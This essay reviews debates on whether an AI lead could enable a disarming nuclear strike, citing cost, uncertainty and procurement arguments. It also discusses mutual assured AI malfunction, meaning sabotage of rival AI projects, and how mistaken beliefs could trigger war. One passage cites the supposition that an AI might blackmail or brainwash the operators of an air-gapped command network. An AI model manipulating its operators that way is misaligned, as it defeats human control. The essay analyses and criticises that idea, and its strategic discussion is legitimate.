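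The defender can also act at random, which no amount of intelligence could predict. If a commander chooses between several plans by tossing a coin in private, an AI can't know the result before the order goes out. A missile that changes course at random is similarly hard to intercept. Randomness is less useful for hiding weapons than for hiding plans, because it helps a submarine less once sensors have found it.

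Fearon adds that the attacker has to block every means of delivery, including ones the defender hasn't yet invented. If missiles became unreliable, states could hide bombs on the seabed, in remote orbits or inside the attacker's own country. Goldstein and Salib describe an even more desperate option, in which a weak state threatens to set off a large stockpile on its own territory and cause a nuclear winter. No missile defence could prevent this.

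Fearon complains that people often answer arguments that a defender could preserve its nuclear deterrent by giving AI new powers. He calls this "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players make up the rules as they go. If the defender disconnects its command network from the internet, someone supposes that the AI will blackmail or brainwash the operators, and if the defender smuggles in bombs, that the AI will detect all smuggling. Fearon argues that if AI could do anything the laws of physics allow, the only rational policy would be to destroy all AI research immediately. He thinks trying to win the race would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with such power.

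This is a good objection to arguments that put no limits on superintelligence. It is less effective against specific claims that engineers can test, such as the claim that satellites could detect a submarine's wake. Fearon thinks AI is unlikely to give leaders high confidence that a disarming strike would succeed against well-hidden forces, but he does not claim that such a strike is impossible.

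Edward Geist, a researcher at RAND, goes further. According to Fearon, Geist's book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) argues that no computer could combine sensor data well enough to make a disarming strike reliable, because the computation becomes too large. For example, if three sensors each detect the same 20 objects, there are about 6 × 10³⁶ ways to match their readings. Decoys add more objects, and the defender can use AI to make them more convincing. Geist and Alvin Moon have since examined other limits that mathematics and physics might place on superintelligence.

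Winter-Levy doubts he would go as far as Geist. His caution seems right, because computers often find good approximate answers to problems that are too large to solve exactly. But an attacker relying on an approximate answer may miss a submarine.

Winter-Levy and Lalwani think deterrence will probably survive if rivals have time to adapt. They are less sure about a takeoff lasting weeks or months, in which the leading state's abilities might improve faster than its rivals could respond. That could open a dangerous "window of vulnerability". Even then, the leading state would need time to test its systems and change its plans. Its president would also have to trust an AI to have located every Chinese weapon, and launch hundreds of nuclear weapons on that basis. Leaders also have a much clearer idea of what nuclear war would look like than of what losing an AI race would mean.

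### Whether AI could make a disarming strike affordable

In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) argues that cost, rather than physical limits, has prevented disarming strikes so far. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor needed to stop it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. But if AI cut the price of the interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missile still cost $1 million, missile defence would be cheaper than attack.

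Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s for a country with a large lead. That country could then build radar satellites that detect submarines' wakes, and laser satellites that could find even stationary submarines down to about 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would follow the submarines, and the same radar satellites would find mobile launchers. Tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles that survived. He also thinks very accurate missiles could use much smaller warheads to destroy silos, killing tens of thousands of people instead of millions. The lower death toll might weaken the moral objections that have restrained leaders.

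His own figures don't support so large a fall in costs. A tenfold reduction would cut the interceptor's price from $10 million to $1 million, the same as the missile's. Reaching $100,000 would take a hundredfold reduction. The defender could also add cheap decoys, and the attacker might need several interceptors for each missile.

Even a tenfold reduction would be difficult. Pimpale looks at two American rocket companies that spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 to 22 percent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on materials, components, and building and launching rockets. If AI made all the research, development, administration and sales free, total costs would fall only two- or threefold. To reach a tenfold reduction, the other costs would also have to fall by roughly 70 to 80 percent. This is possible, because many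 components are expensive mainly due to the research and testing behind them. Pimpale's example is a satellite instrument that costs more than $100,000 but may contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of parts.

A rich country might not need such a favourable ratio. The United States could spend several dollars for each dollar Russia spent and still win an arms race. So the problems with Pimpale's numbers don't undermine his general point that an AI lead would make it cheaper to threaten a rival's nuclear forces.

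He and Fearon disagree mainly about whether cost or uncertainty has protected those forces. If it was cost, a state with cheap enough satellites, drones and interceptors could eventually overcome it. If it was uncertainty, more equipment would help but might never be enough. Extra sensors can reduce the chance of missing a submarine, for example, but they can't show whether the rival has hidden a bomb in a shipping container. Fearon's view is more convincing on whether leaders would dare to attack, because they would need to be confident about weapons they had never seen.

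Goldstein and Salib are less certain than either of them. Aschenbrenner claims that superintelligence could find nuclear weapons with new sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Goldstein and Salib think he could be right, but note that nuclear weapons are simple devices that don't depend on a network, and that physics limits how far a submarine's noise can travel. In their view, an AI that could defeat these weapons would threaten international security whoever built it, because other countries would take extreme risks to save their deterrents.

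### Whether slow procurement protects the defender

Armed forces are slow to buy and deploy new equipment, which usually helps the defender. An attacker has to finish its satellites, drones and interceptors before it can strike, and rivals can watch many of them being launched. The United States, for example, does not plan to launch the first satellite of one radar network until 2028.

The defender builds slowly too, and a new submarine takes years. But the defender doesn't have to match everything the attacker builds, because only a few of its weapons need to survive, while the attacker has to find nearly all of them. It can send more of its existing submarines to sea, move its missile trucks more often, and put up decoys and netting long before the attacker's network is complete.

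The defender's advantage is smaller if the attacker's breakthrough is in software. The United States probably already collects more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. A better AI might find mobile launchers in that data without any new equipment, and the defender might not notice the change. Slow procurement would then hurt the defender, which wouldn't know that it needed more decoys. A seven-month lead matters much more here than in a contest to build satellites. Nuclear states can reduce the danger by adopting cheap countermeasures before they have evidence that they need them.

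Countries with small arsenals are more vulnerable. Britain relies entirely on submarines, so a breakthrough in finding them would threaten its whole deterrent. North Korea has far fewer missiles than Russia, so a defence that Russia could easily overwhelm might stop most of North Korea's. A state that leads in AI might therefore be able to disarm a minor nuclear power years before it could disarm Russia or China, if it ever could.

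### Sabotaging AI before the lead matures

A state that feared losing its nuclear deterrent might attack a rival's AI projects before they could help build better weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this threat into a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. Under MAIM, a state would have less reason to seek dominance through superintelligence because it would expect other states to sabotage its project.

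Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, move on to open cyberattacks, and bomb data centres only as a last resort. In a later defence of the idea, *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue that AI projects are easy targets. Large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground, many laboratories have poor security, and the supply of advanced chips depends on a few vulnerable companies.

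The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM) recalls mutual assured destruction, in which each side threatens to retaliate after a nuclear attack. But Wildeford and Delaney stress in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that under MAIM, a state would act before its rival's AI project succeeded. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and think it answers some objections. For example, they argue that sabotage can deter even if its victim never learns who was responsible, because the victim still loses its project.

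Rivals would first have to detect a dangerous project in time. In *Refining MAIM*, written for the AI safety organisation MIRI, David Abecassis explains that the approach depends on finding a stage of AI development that outsiders can observe and interrupt before superintelligence arrives. He warns that the final stage might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts give it months or years. If the final stage does take that long, rivals would have time to respond, but a seven-month lead would also be less likely to be decisive. Sabotage would be most urgent if takeoff took only a few weeks, but it would also be hardest to arrange in that time.

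States would also need to agree roughly on what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest fully autonomous AI research as the trigger. Since companies are automating their research gradually, it may be hard to say when one has crossed this line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence often works without a precise line. American generals have suggested that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack, and no state has tested how destructive it would have to be. But everyone would notice if the American power grid failed, whereas a company can automate its research in secret, so inspections would help more than a better definition of the trigger.

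The threat of sabotage may not deter a determined state. The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that a government that stops its own project loses much the same thing as one whose project is sabotaged, so it might as well continue and hope to succeed. Hendrycks and Khoja think the threat would still slow the government down, because it would have to spend money on protection. The government would also reveal its intentions if it continued despite repeated warnings.

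Sabotage could also start the war it was meant to prevent. A missile strike on an American data centre would be an attack on a nuclear power, so the threat of nuclear retaliation that protects a lagging state from conquest also protects the leader's AI from open attack. Covert sabotage carries less risk of retaliation but may become harder as AI improves security. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that if covert sabotage became impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the race to superintelligence creates these dangers with or without MAIM, and that clear warnings and inspections would reduce them.

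### How a mistaken belief could start a war

Even if Fearon is right and AI can't overcome nuclear deterrence, a government might attack because it believes otherwise. Karl Mueller makes this point in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, arguing that stability depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders expect it to do.

A government could decide to sabotage its rival even if the rival had little chance of dominating it, because the decision depends on what the government believes. For example, suppose it puts the harm of being dominated at 100 and the harm it would suffer from sabotaging its rival, including likely retaliation, at 20. Suppose it also thinks sabotage has an even chance of preventing domination. Sabotage then looks worthwhile if the government believes there is more than a 40 percent chance that its rival will otherwise dominate it (0.4 × 0.5 × 100 = 20), even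 if the real chance is 1 percent.

Leaders who see their position getting worse may also accept poor odds, as Japan's did when they attacked the United States in 1941. A state that expected to lose the AI race might even accept the destruction of its own AI industry if it could destroy its rival's more advanced one. Threatening to respond in kind would not deter such a state.

Mueller allows that China might not attack American laboratories. China might prefer to let the United States make the discoveries, then steal or copy them and use them better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the American government could control AI built by a private company. In either case, an attack would gain them little.

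To make an attack less likely, Mueller recommends that the leading country protect its AI, get better at identifying saboteurs, and avoid exaggerating what AI will do for its armed forces. Avoiding exaggeration is difficult in the United States, where companies attract investors by making large claims about AI. He also suggests talks with China about shared risks, so that both sides have more to lose from a conflict.

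Mueller's advice to protect AI projects conflicts with Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which works only if those projects remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see heavy protection as a serious escalation. Mueller thinks most protective measures threaten nobody, and that obvious weaknesses invite attack. Protection is probably safer if the rival's fears are mistaken, because it makes a needless attack less likely to succeed. But if the leader is close to being able to disarm its rival, protecting its data centres from sabotage could leave the rival with no options except launching missiles or surrendering.
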